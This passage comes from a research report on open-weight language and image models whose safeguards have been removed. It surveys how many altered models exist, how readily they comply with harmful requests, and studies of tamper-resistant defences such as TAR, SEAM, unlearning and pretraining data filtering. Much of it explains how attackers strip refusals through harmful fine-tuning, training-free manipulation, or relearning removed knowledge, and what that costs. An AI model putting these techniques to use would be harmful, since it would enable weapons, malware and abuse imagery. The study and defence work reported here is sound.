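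The claim about downloads is also plausible. It implies an average of about 3,700 per model, compared with about 5,500 per repository with a known download count in Sokhansanj's data. Downloads vary widely around both averages. In Sokhansanj's data, models from five accounts made up 60.6% of all downloads, so a typical altered model probably has far fewer than the average.

### What altered models do with dangerous requests

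People who upload an altered model may exaggerate how well they removed its safeguards, so researchers have tested some of these models with requests that a safeguarded model should refuse. Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. Small altered models sometimes complied as readily as much larger ones. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade the responses and checked 300 of them by hand, agreeing with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of those cases.

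In a similar test, Lin and colleagues sent 55 requests to 84 models that their method had classified as uncensored and 22 that it had not. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests, compared with 23.1% for the rest. The team counted any response as an answer unless it contained one of 227 typical refusal phrases, so an evasive or incoherent reply could count as an answer. They therefore also had language models rate how harmful the responses were from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 4.24 for the uncensored models' responses and 1.94 for the others.

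The security company Alice, which worked with the Financial Times on its tests, found higher rates. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that Alice altered six models itself and gave them 110 requests about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and violent extremism. The original models consistently refused, while the altered versions complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. One model that had refused every request complied with all of them after it was altered. Alice sells protection against dangerous AI output, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the difference in rates could also come from the methods. Alice used a recent and effective tool on every model, while the academic researchers tested altered models they found online, which included older and less successful attempts.

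The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism got comparable results in July 2026 when it piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It tested 27 text models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in its catalogue. The user stated a harmful purpose in one version of the requests, gave no particular purpose in another, and claimed a harmless one such as research in the third. Each model had one chance to respond to each request, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses.

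Two of the 27 models were altered, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The pilot also exposed weak safeguards in unaltered models. Across the whole group, 57% of responses were full refusals, and 15% began with a warning but then provided the content. Average compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

These averages help show how much a malicious user gains from an altered model. The fully compliant altered model was 83 percentage points more likely than the average model to help someone who openly states a harmful purpose, and 58 points more likely to help someone who claims to be a researcher. Both gaps would be somewhat larger if the averages excluded the two altered models. Removing refusals therefore helps both kinds of user a great deal, but it helps more when the user is unwilling to lie. However,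 two altered models are too few to represent thousands, and the organisation chose them as a worst case.

Compliance rates also don't show whether the answers are correct or useful. Confident but wrong instructions count as compliance, even though they may cause a crime to fail. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this by running equivalent web searches and grading how much each response added to the results. It judged that about a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Most came from unaltered models, so this result is mainly a warning about safeguards that are still in place.

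Live demonstrations have had more political influence than these tests. In April 2026, researchers and students from NCITE (2026) let members of Congress type their own requests into altered models, and they returned in September to do the same for a larger audience. The House Homeland Security Committee has published an account of a comparison from the centre's research, in which users asked a safeguarded model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The safeguarded model refused, while the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. Such demonstrations show that altered models exist and are easy to obtain, but a few chosen requests cannot show how often anyone misuses them.

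### Sexual images of real people

The censuses above cover only text models. Sokhansanj left out image generators because they tend to be much smaller than language models, so more people can run and alter them at home, which makes their spread harder to track. The text figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many people remove the safeguards from image models, and that number may well be higher.

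For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined the most widely used image applications on Hugging Face Spaces, where anyone can host a model for others to use through a web page, and set up applications of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These made up about 61% of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of cases. AI Forensics also found that 6.7% targeted a minor, and any image that fulfilled such a request would be child sexual abuse material.

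The operators of these applications decide whether to include a filter, so visitors did not have to remove one. One operator who leaves it out can expose many people to abuse without adding to the counts of altered models. The investigation covered requests, so its percentages do not measure how many images the applications produced or how many people shared them. The percentages also do not represent image generation in general, because people looking for sexual images will tend to use applications that allow them.

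### From downloads to users and harms

Altered models clearly account for a small part of all model downloads, even though the available counts differ in period and method. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, while a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found more than 3 billion downloads from November 2023 to March 2026.

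Download totals are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, and Hugging Face does not publish the number of different users behind them. The totals can overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again on each new machine, generating hundreds of downloads. They can also understate it, because a single download is enough to run a public service with thousands of users, and people can pass files on without going back to Hugging Face. Sokhansanj could find no download figures for 837 of the repositories.

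The software people build around altered models gives a better idea of why they want them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. The company classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average, so most probably have few users.

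Lin and colleagues examined 188 public web-based AI applications from seven online directories and identified 52 that ran on uncensored models, mostly for purposes such as erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and hacking. They also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers advice. WXXI News reported individual cases, including a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model for research on explosives. This is good evidence that criminals and extremists are interested in altered models, but it doesn't show how many have succeeded with them.

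Until recently, most people who wanted to use an altered model had to run it themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on a large marketplace for hosted AI. In 2026, however, a company began to sell access to altered models through a web browser or programming interface, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. The company says it wants to help security professionals imitate attackers. Customers can add their own filters, and the company is working on measures against violent uses, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Customers of such a service don't need a powerful computer, so more people can use larger altered models. But like any other host, the company can monitor its customers and close accounts.

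Estimating the harm that altered models cause requires knowing what their users would have done without them. Some would have found the same information with a search engine or tricked a safeguarded chatbot, and others would have given up. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI was used as an operational assistant. The tracker covers AI tools of every kind, so its totals cannot be attributed to missing safeguards.

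Experiments that give people different tools for the same task can get closer to an answer. Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, studied people who used language models to come up with new and harmful ideas in response to a social threat. A tool with constraints suppressed harmful ideas, which suggests that safeguards affect what people plan as well as what a chatbot writes. The study measured only ideas, however, and most people who have a harmful idea never act on it. The finding supports keeping safeguards where possible, but it cannot be used to estimate the number of crimes from a count of altered models.

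## Can safeguards trained into the weights resist removal?

A safeguard stored in the weights stays in place when someone runs the model with different software, but the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that people can undo it in other ways. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive further training, and others have tested these safeguards by attacking them.

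### How refusal training works and why it is fragile

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and picks up dangerous knowledge along with everything else. The developer then trains it on example requests and pairs each harmful one with a refusal. Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a single example the loss is

L = −log p,

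where p is the probability that the model assigns to the desired response. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.05 (an invented figure), the loss is 3.0. At a probability of 0.95 it is only 0.05. Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

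Many developers add preference training, which uses two responses to the same request, such as a refusal and a harmful answer. It raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

But neither method erases what the model learned in pretraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, observe that attackers who fine-tune a model often only need to remove its refusals, because the model already has the harmful knowledge. A small amount of further training can shift the probabilities back. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of training steps have repeatedly been enough to undo even the best ordinary safety training.

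### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo an in-weight safeguard. Researchers usually count training steps, but they can also count examples, computing time or money. One way to define it is

R = the lowest cost of any change to the model after which H ≥ h and U ≥ (1 − d) × U₀.

H is the harmfulness of the altered model's answers, and h is the level that counts as a failure. U is the altered model's ordinary ability, U₀ is that ability before the change, and d is the share of it that an attacker would be willing to lose.

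The condition on ability matters because an attack can also make a model much less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) retrained the language model Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible by their measure, without limiting the damage to its ability. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to any request but give little useful help.

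R is hard to measure because it depends on the attack that needs the fewest steps, out of all those anyone could find. If a tester breaks a safeguard in 500 steps, R is at most 500 steps, and someone else may need only 50. If the tester fails to break it, a better attack may still exist. Developers who try only a few attacks on their own defence will tend to overestimate its strength. Tests that only send prompts to the model are even less informative. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that they give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour that prompts could produce, and that they cannot fully assess the risks of an open-weight model.

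### Unlearning and scrambled representations

A provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for its customers can adjust the training process to protect the safeguards, or repair the model afterwards. The provider can do neither once the weights are public, so Hossain and colleagues concentrate on defences that a developer can build in before release.

One such defence is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a particular body of knowledge. In its simplest form, the developer minimises

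J = L(keep) − λ × L(forget).

L(keep) is the loss on ordinary text and L(forget) is the loss on the dangerous material. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the dangerous material, while the first term protects its other abilities. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. A model that scores badly on questions about a subject can regain the knowledge after a little training. Casper and colleagues found that unlearning, too, has repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning. They also discuss teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that someone who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. So far, such beliefs do not carry over reliably to related questions, and changing one belief can alter others.

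Other defences change the model's internal representations. When a language model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and later layers use these numbers to produce the answer. The developer can train the model so that these numbers become noise, or at least very different from before, whenever the request is harmful. A second training term keeps the numbers for harmless requests close to their original values. Circuit breakers, also called representation routing, are a well-known example. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) instead pulls the representations of different harmful requests together, which makes it harder for the model to give a detailed answer to any one of them.

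Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on internal representations. It disturbs them during training in ways that would normally produce harmful answers, and the model learns to behave safely anyway.

### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for being safe in its current state. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposes to reward it for staying safe after an attack. The method is called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), and each round of training has three parts:

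1. The program copies the current model and subjects the copy to several steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning.
2. It measures how strongly the attacked copy favours harmful answers over refusals.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would produce a safer copy next time, while preserving the original's ordinary ability.

In symbols, the developer minimises

J(θ) = average of H(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks a + λ × K(θ).

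Here θ is the model's weights and a(θ) is the weights after an attack. H measures harm after the attack, so it does not directly measure how safe the model is beforehand. K penalizes the model for losing ordinary ability. In the version Kuo and colleagues describe, K combines the loss on harmless text with the distance between the model's internal representations and the original model's.

As an example with invented numbers, model A has a harm score of 0.02 before an attack and 0.80 after it, with no ability penalty. Model B scores 0.05 before and 0.30 after, with an ability penalty of 0.20. Ordinary safety training would favour A. TAR adds the harm score after the attack to λ times the ability penalty, and favours the model with the lower total. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, so TAR favours B. With λ = 3, B's total rises to 0.90, so TAR favours A. The developer has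 to decide how much ordinary ability is worth giving up for resistance.

Several other defences simulate attacks. Booster simulates only one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that this step achieves as little as possible. AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains a second neural network to produce harmful modifications while the main model learns to withstand them. With all such methods, a real attacker may do something the simulation left out. Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against a wider range might give more general protection.

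The defence also must not block legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons for using an open-weight model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tested this by fine-tuning a model on economics texts after TAR had suppressed its biological and chemical weapons knowledge. According to the paper, the protected model could still benefit from harmless fine-tuning.

### Models that destroy their own abilities

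Another way to protect a model is to make it self-destruct. Harmful fine-tuning still works, but it damages the model's general ability so badly that the result is useless. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, a method of this kind.

SEAM relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let g(h) be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g(b) the gradient of the loss on ordinary, benign ones. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers moves the weights by −η × g(h), where η is a small step size. For a small step, the loss on ordinary answers changes by approximately

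ΔL(b) ≈ −η × [g(h) · g(b)].

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the attack leaves ordinary ability intact or even improves it. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the attack raises the ordinary loss. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity between the two gradients.

If a model has only two weights, with g(h) = (3, 4), g(b) = (−4, −3) and η = 0.01, the cosine similarity is −0.96 and one harmful step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24. If g(b) were (4, 3) instead, the same step would lower the ordinary loss by about 0.24. The calculation is the same for real models, which have billions of weights.

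SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds a term, −log L(h), that makes harmful answers less likely. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating as L(h) grows. Raising L(h) from 1 to 2 lowers the term by 0.69, but raising L(h) from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.10.

The formula holds only for small steps from the released weights. The gradients change as the weights move, so an attacker may find a way to fine-tune the model that damages it less. Self-destruction also happens only if the attacker fine-tunes the model, so it doesn't stop someone who can get harmful answers without training.

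### Erasing concepts from image models

Image generators often have no trained refusals, so developers who want an in-weight safeguard may try to erase a concept such as nudity. Concept erasure is unlearning for pictures. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each picture away from unwanted content while the program is running, whereas concept erasure trains a similar correction into the model. When the prompt names an unwanted concept c, one approach teaches the model to replace its usual noise prediction with

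ε(z) − η × [ε(z, c) − ε(z)],

where the original model supplies the predictions in the formula and η is the strength of the correction. The prompt then pushes the picture away from c.

However, a user who has pictures of the erased concept can still teach it to the model again by retraining on them. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that many offenders are willing to use modified models, though it doesn't measure how long concept erasure lasts.

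### What independent tests found

Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers carried out the attacks, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a step can use several examples, but Hossain and colleagues, whose team includes Casper, also put the claims at thousands of steps. Models with defences that did last longer tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

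Comparing defences is difficult because each paper uses its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put defences through the same tests. They tested 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, released by that defence's developers.

The team used nine attacks on each model. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the kind an honest customer might do, six retrained the model to comply with harmful requests, and one manipulated its internal representations while it was running. For each of the eight attacks that involved training, the team tried 40 settings on every model, for a total of 6,720 runs. It then picked the setting that produced the most harmful model without reducing ordinary ability by more than 10%.

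The team measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The team measured ordinary ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. The questions have ten options, so guessing scores about 0.10.

Each of the 21 models had a harm score above 0.74 after at least one attack. Across the models, the score averaged 0.84 after the most effective attack and 0.76 after the weakest of the six harmful retraining methods. Smaller models often had lower scores, mainly because they gave worse answers. After an attack, the smallest Qwen model without post-training refused about as often as another more than ten times its size.

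Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests with only 64 harmful examples, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86. Ordinary post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse, had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After attacks, post-trained Qwen models were slightly less harmful than those without post-training. Post-trained Llama models were more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied.

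The added defences made little difference to deliberate attacks, and those that lowered the scores most also seriously damaged ordinary ability. The table compares versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues trained the last two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, themselves. CTRL rewrites training data to favour safe answers, and T-Vaccine disturbs selected layers during training.

| Added defence | Harm score after malicious attacks | Ordinary ability before any attack |
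|---|---|---|
| None | Average 0.85, worst 0.88 | About 0.45 |
| CRL | Average 0.85, worst 0.87 | About 0.45 |
| TAR | Worst 0.76 | About 0.18 |
| CTRL or T-Vaccine | Average at least 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

TAR had the clearest effect. After malicious attacks, the protected model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But the size of the benefit depends on the grader. A second, smaller grading model gave TAR an average harm score of 0.41, compared with 0.76 without a defence, which looks like a much larger improvement than the one in the table.

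TAR greatly reduces a model's ordinary ability. Part of the fall from 0.45 to 0.18 came from answers in the wrong format, but the model still scored only 0.24 under a more forgiving grader. TAR's developers had reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on an older and easier test. Few people would choose such a model over an undefended one of the same size, so the defence would protect only the few copies in use.

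CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced models' ordinary ability to the level of guessing or below. The defences may not be entirely to blame. Hossain and colleagues got an equally poor result when they trained on CTRL's data without its method, and the original tests of T-Vaccine measured ordinary ability only after further fine-tuning. Careful tuning of these methods might preserve more ability, but the results give no reason to expect strong protection.

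The team also retrained three models with each of seven defences, using the settings from the original papers. The average harm score changed by no more than 0.04 on two of the models with Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune (which trains only neurons linked to safety) and SDD (which, like SEAM, is meant to make a model degrade under harmful fine-tuning). TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

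Hossain and colleagues described CRL, then called Triplet, as a leading defence when they first released the study in February 2026, but they dropped that description from the final version in August. Rankings can change with the choice of attacks and settings, so a defence that does well in a single comparison still needs more testing.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned Booster for this attack, it reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against a full-strength attack, the same defences left the score at 0.82 or higher.

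Tamper resistance matters for honest users, who can weaken a safeguard without meaning to. Harmless fine-tuning produced an average harm score of 0.35 on the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL reduced this to 0.26, with no visible loss of ordinary ability. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents isn't trying to remove the refusals, so it won't search through 40 settings for one that removes them. For such users, modest tamper resistance may be enough.

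The benchmark mostly covers small models. It tests whether models refuse, and leaves out those that never learned the dangerous material. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says today's defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once others can modify it.

### Tampering without training

Most research on tamper resistance assumes that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this assumption is too narrow. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can also manipulate its instructions or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than training.

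The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, a general open-weight model; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which received its safety training during pretraining; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructing safeguard. Both kinds of manipulation substantially increased the share of harmful responses. Kuo and colleagues also found that simple attacks without fine-tuning could get past TAR and SEAM, though TAR resisted them better.

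This is unsurprising for the self-destructing model, since an attack without training never triggers the collapse. TAR has a similar gap because it prepares the model only for fine-tuning. Both defences also leave much of the harmful knowledge in the model, where another attack may reach it.

Attacks without training are not always the strongest. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the one attack that manipulated internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and will probably first try those that require the least effort. If a safeguard withstands 5,000 training steps but a method without training defeats it within minutes, it delays an attacker by only those minutes.

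The stage at which a developer adds the safeguard also seems to matter. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared ten models before and after removing their refusals with a method that requires no training. Models that relied only on refusals were the most fragile, while those whose developers had also filtered, rephrased and labelled the pretraining data were partly robust.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

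Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome. The argument is sound in principle, because someone who holds the weights can keep training until almost nothing of the original behaviour is left. At worst, they would have to teach the model the dangerous material from scratch.

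*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) claims to establish fundamental limits on safeguards that work by slowing harmful fine-tuning. It recommends that researchers look instead at cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture.

A safeguard that can be removed is still useful if removing it is expensive enough, but the estimated costs are low. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack on a model that resists thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If 3,000 steps cost $30, or one cent per step, the several hundred steps that the best defences have withstood would cost a few dollars. A defence would have to withstand 3 million steps to raise the cost to $30,000. Larger models cost more per step, but 3 million steps is thousands of times more than the best defences have withstood.

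An attacker may need several attempts to find settings that work, so the total cost can exceed that of a single run. Forty attempts at $30 each would cost $1,200. The attacker also needs time and skill, but skill is becoming less of an obstacle. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that capable AI agents can take over much of the engineering, which leaves expense as the main barrier.

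Removing a safeguard has to be expensive enough to deter everyone who might share the altered model, because only one person needs to pay. If someone spends $30,000 on altering a model and shares it, 10,000 people can download the copy for free. A price of $30,000 would probably discourage most of the hobbyists who now upload altered models, but a criminal group or a government could afford it. If an equally capable model doesn't resist tampering, attackers will use that one instead, so a defence is much more useful if most developers of comparable models adopt it.

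These objections apply most strongly to safeguards that only teach a model to refuse. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker can restore compliance with a small set of easily collected examples. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to supply it, and good data on making a weapon is much harder to find than examples of a chatbot complying. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the need to supply this data would be, but it gives developers a reason to remove the material before pretraining.

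## Does it help to keep dangerous material out of the training data?

Refusals and filters are meant to hold back something the model can already do. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, gives the example of a bomb. A model that hasn't learned how to make one is unlikely to be much help, even if it never refuses a request. If the unfiltered output G(x) contains nothing dangerous, it doesn't matter who controls the filter.

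### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a large experiment in which they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). The models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference between them should come from the documents the team had removed from the training data.

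The team wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be risky, so they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. They filtered the training data in up to two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
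2. A small classifier scored the remaining documents, and the program removed those above a threshold.

The keyword search takes little compute and misses few relevant documents, but it flags a lot of harmless text. In one test, just over a third of the documents were relevant. The search caught 98% of these, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents are much rarer on the web, so an even larger share of the flagged ones must be harmless there.

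Training had two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of instructions. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%. The team set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the weak filter was cautious. A version that used the classifier in both phases with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.9% of documents in the first phase and 2.0% in the second.

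O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering added only 0.83% to the number of calculations in a training run, even with both stages used throughout. The overhead looks larger in machine time, perhaps because filtering used the processors less efficiently. Filtering took 1.5 days on 80 processors, compared with about five days on 128 to train one model. But a developer has to filter a dataset only once, no matter how many models are trained on it.

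The table shows the share of correct answers before any attack. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. In the second test, the model did not see the four options together, so it could not pick an answer by comparing them.

| Training data | Biology test, options shown | Biology test, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
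| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored at about chance level when the prompt did not include the answer options, and their ordinary ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

The first biology test leaves out 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. Test-taking tricks work on such questions, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set. The remaining questions are a better measure of knowledge, but the unfiltered model knew little. It scored only 18 points above chance on them, and filtering removed about half of that margin. The team had trained the models only until the unfiltered one reached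 50% on the full set, and none of them could compete with other open models of their size. A much more capable model might work out more from the documents that remain.

### How the filtered models withstood fine-tuning

To attack the models, the team fine-tuned them on 24,453 scientific papers about the unwanted topics, including papers from which the makers of WMDP-Bio had drawn questions. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved on the biology test, but according to EleutherAI, the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. An unfiltered model with circuit breakers, which scramble the internal representations of harmful requests, returned to the level of the unfiltered model without them after a little training. In independent tests, the best defences that developers add after pretraining have lasted several hundred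 steps.

When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, the circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

EleutherAI calls this "tamper resistance" rather than "robustness" because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. It hopes the resistance will be enough against people who have little data.

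### The price of relearning

The computing for such an attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one of the Deep Ignorance fine-tuning runs at about $50 and conclude that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100. The filtered models did not fully catch up under this attack, so complete recovery might cost more. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak barrier, because someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand.

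O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars collecting good material, and also find experts. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, but that figure is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. It also covered exam questions and other subjects, such as computer security, and the biology texts were published papers that an attacker could look up. No one knows how much truly dangerous material a model would need to become useful.

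Filtering can be easy to defeat when the removed data are public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing those proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on others. The loss was greatest in the largest models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

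Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost less than $80. Larger models needed more computing, which could become a substantial barrier if the trend continues to much larger sizes. The largest model also regained part of its ability to predict mutations in viral proteins when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned it only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. These tests measure how well a model makes predictions about viruses, and they stress that nobody has worked out how such scores relate to a person's ability to cause harm.

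A developer can also use the removed documents to train against the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical 20% of a web dataset, measured in tokens, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, that step is

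θ ← θ + c × η × g(F),

where θ is the weights, g(F) is the gradient of the loss on the removed documents, η is the ordinary step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient instead of adding it.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model that had only undergone filtering needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with added suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. The added suppression barely affected how well the models predicted general text. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model had processed in pretraining, so the attack still took very little compute.

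| Experiment | Largest model | Material removed | Further training needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Papers and web pages on risky biology | Still below it after 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Proteins from viruses | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, under $80 |
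| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Language model, 1 billion parameters | The most medical fifth of the data | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Language model, 1 billion parameters | The same | 2.09 million tokens |

The figures in the last column vary so much partly because the teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style. Their result of 0.10 million tokens therefore shows that a filtered model can recover quickly by some measures, but it does not refute the Deep Ignorance result.

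### Why missing knowledge does not guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a developer cannot prove a filtered model is safe just by showing that the dangerous material never entered its weights. They measure what is left in a model by its mutual information with the removed material, which is zero if studying the model would not help anyone guess that material. The proof would have to show that a model with zero mutual information always relearns the material slowly.

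Their simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the model's output is a × x, and the attacker wants the output to equal x. The developer releases the model with a = 0. The output is then always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The loss is

L(a) = ½ × (a − 1)².

At a = 0 the slope of this curve is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, where the model answers perfectly.

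A second example has two weights, a and b, and the output a × b × x. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, and one step again produces a perfect model. If both weights are 0, the output is also always 0, but training never starts, because a small change to either weight alone leaves the output at 0. The two versions contain equally little information, yet only the first can relearn. The difference is less extreme in large models, but different sets of weights can still produce the same outputs and learn at different speeds.

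Rosati and colleagues tested this on two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its outputs the same, but made it learn faster. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and tested them on another 100. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median. The runs differed only in the order of the questions.

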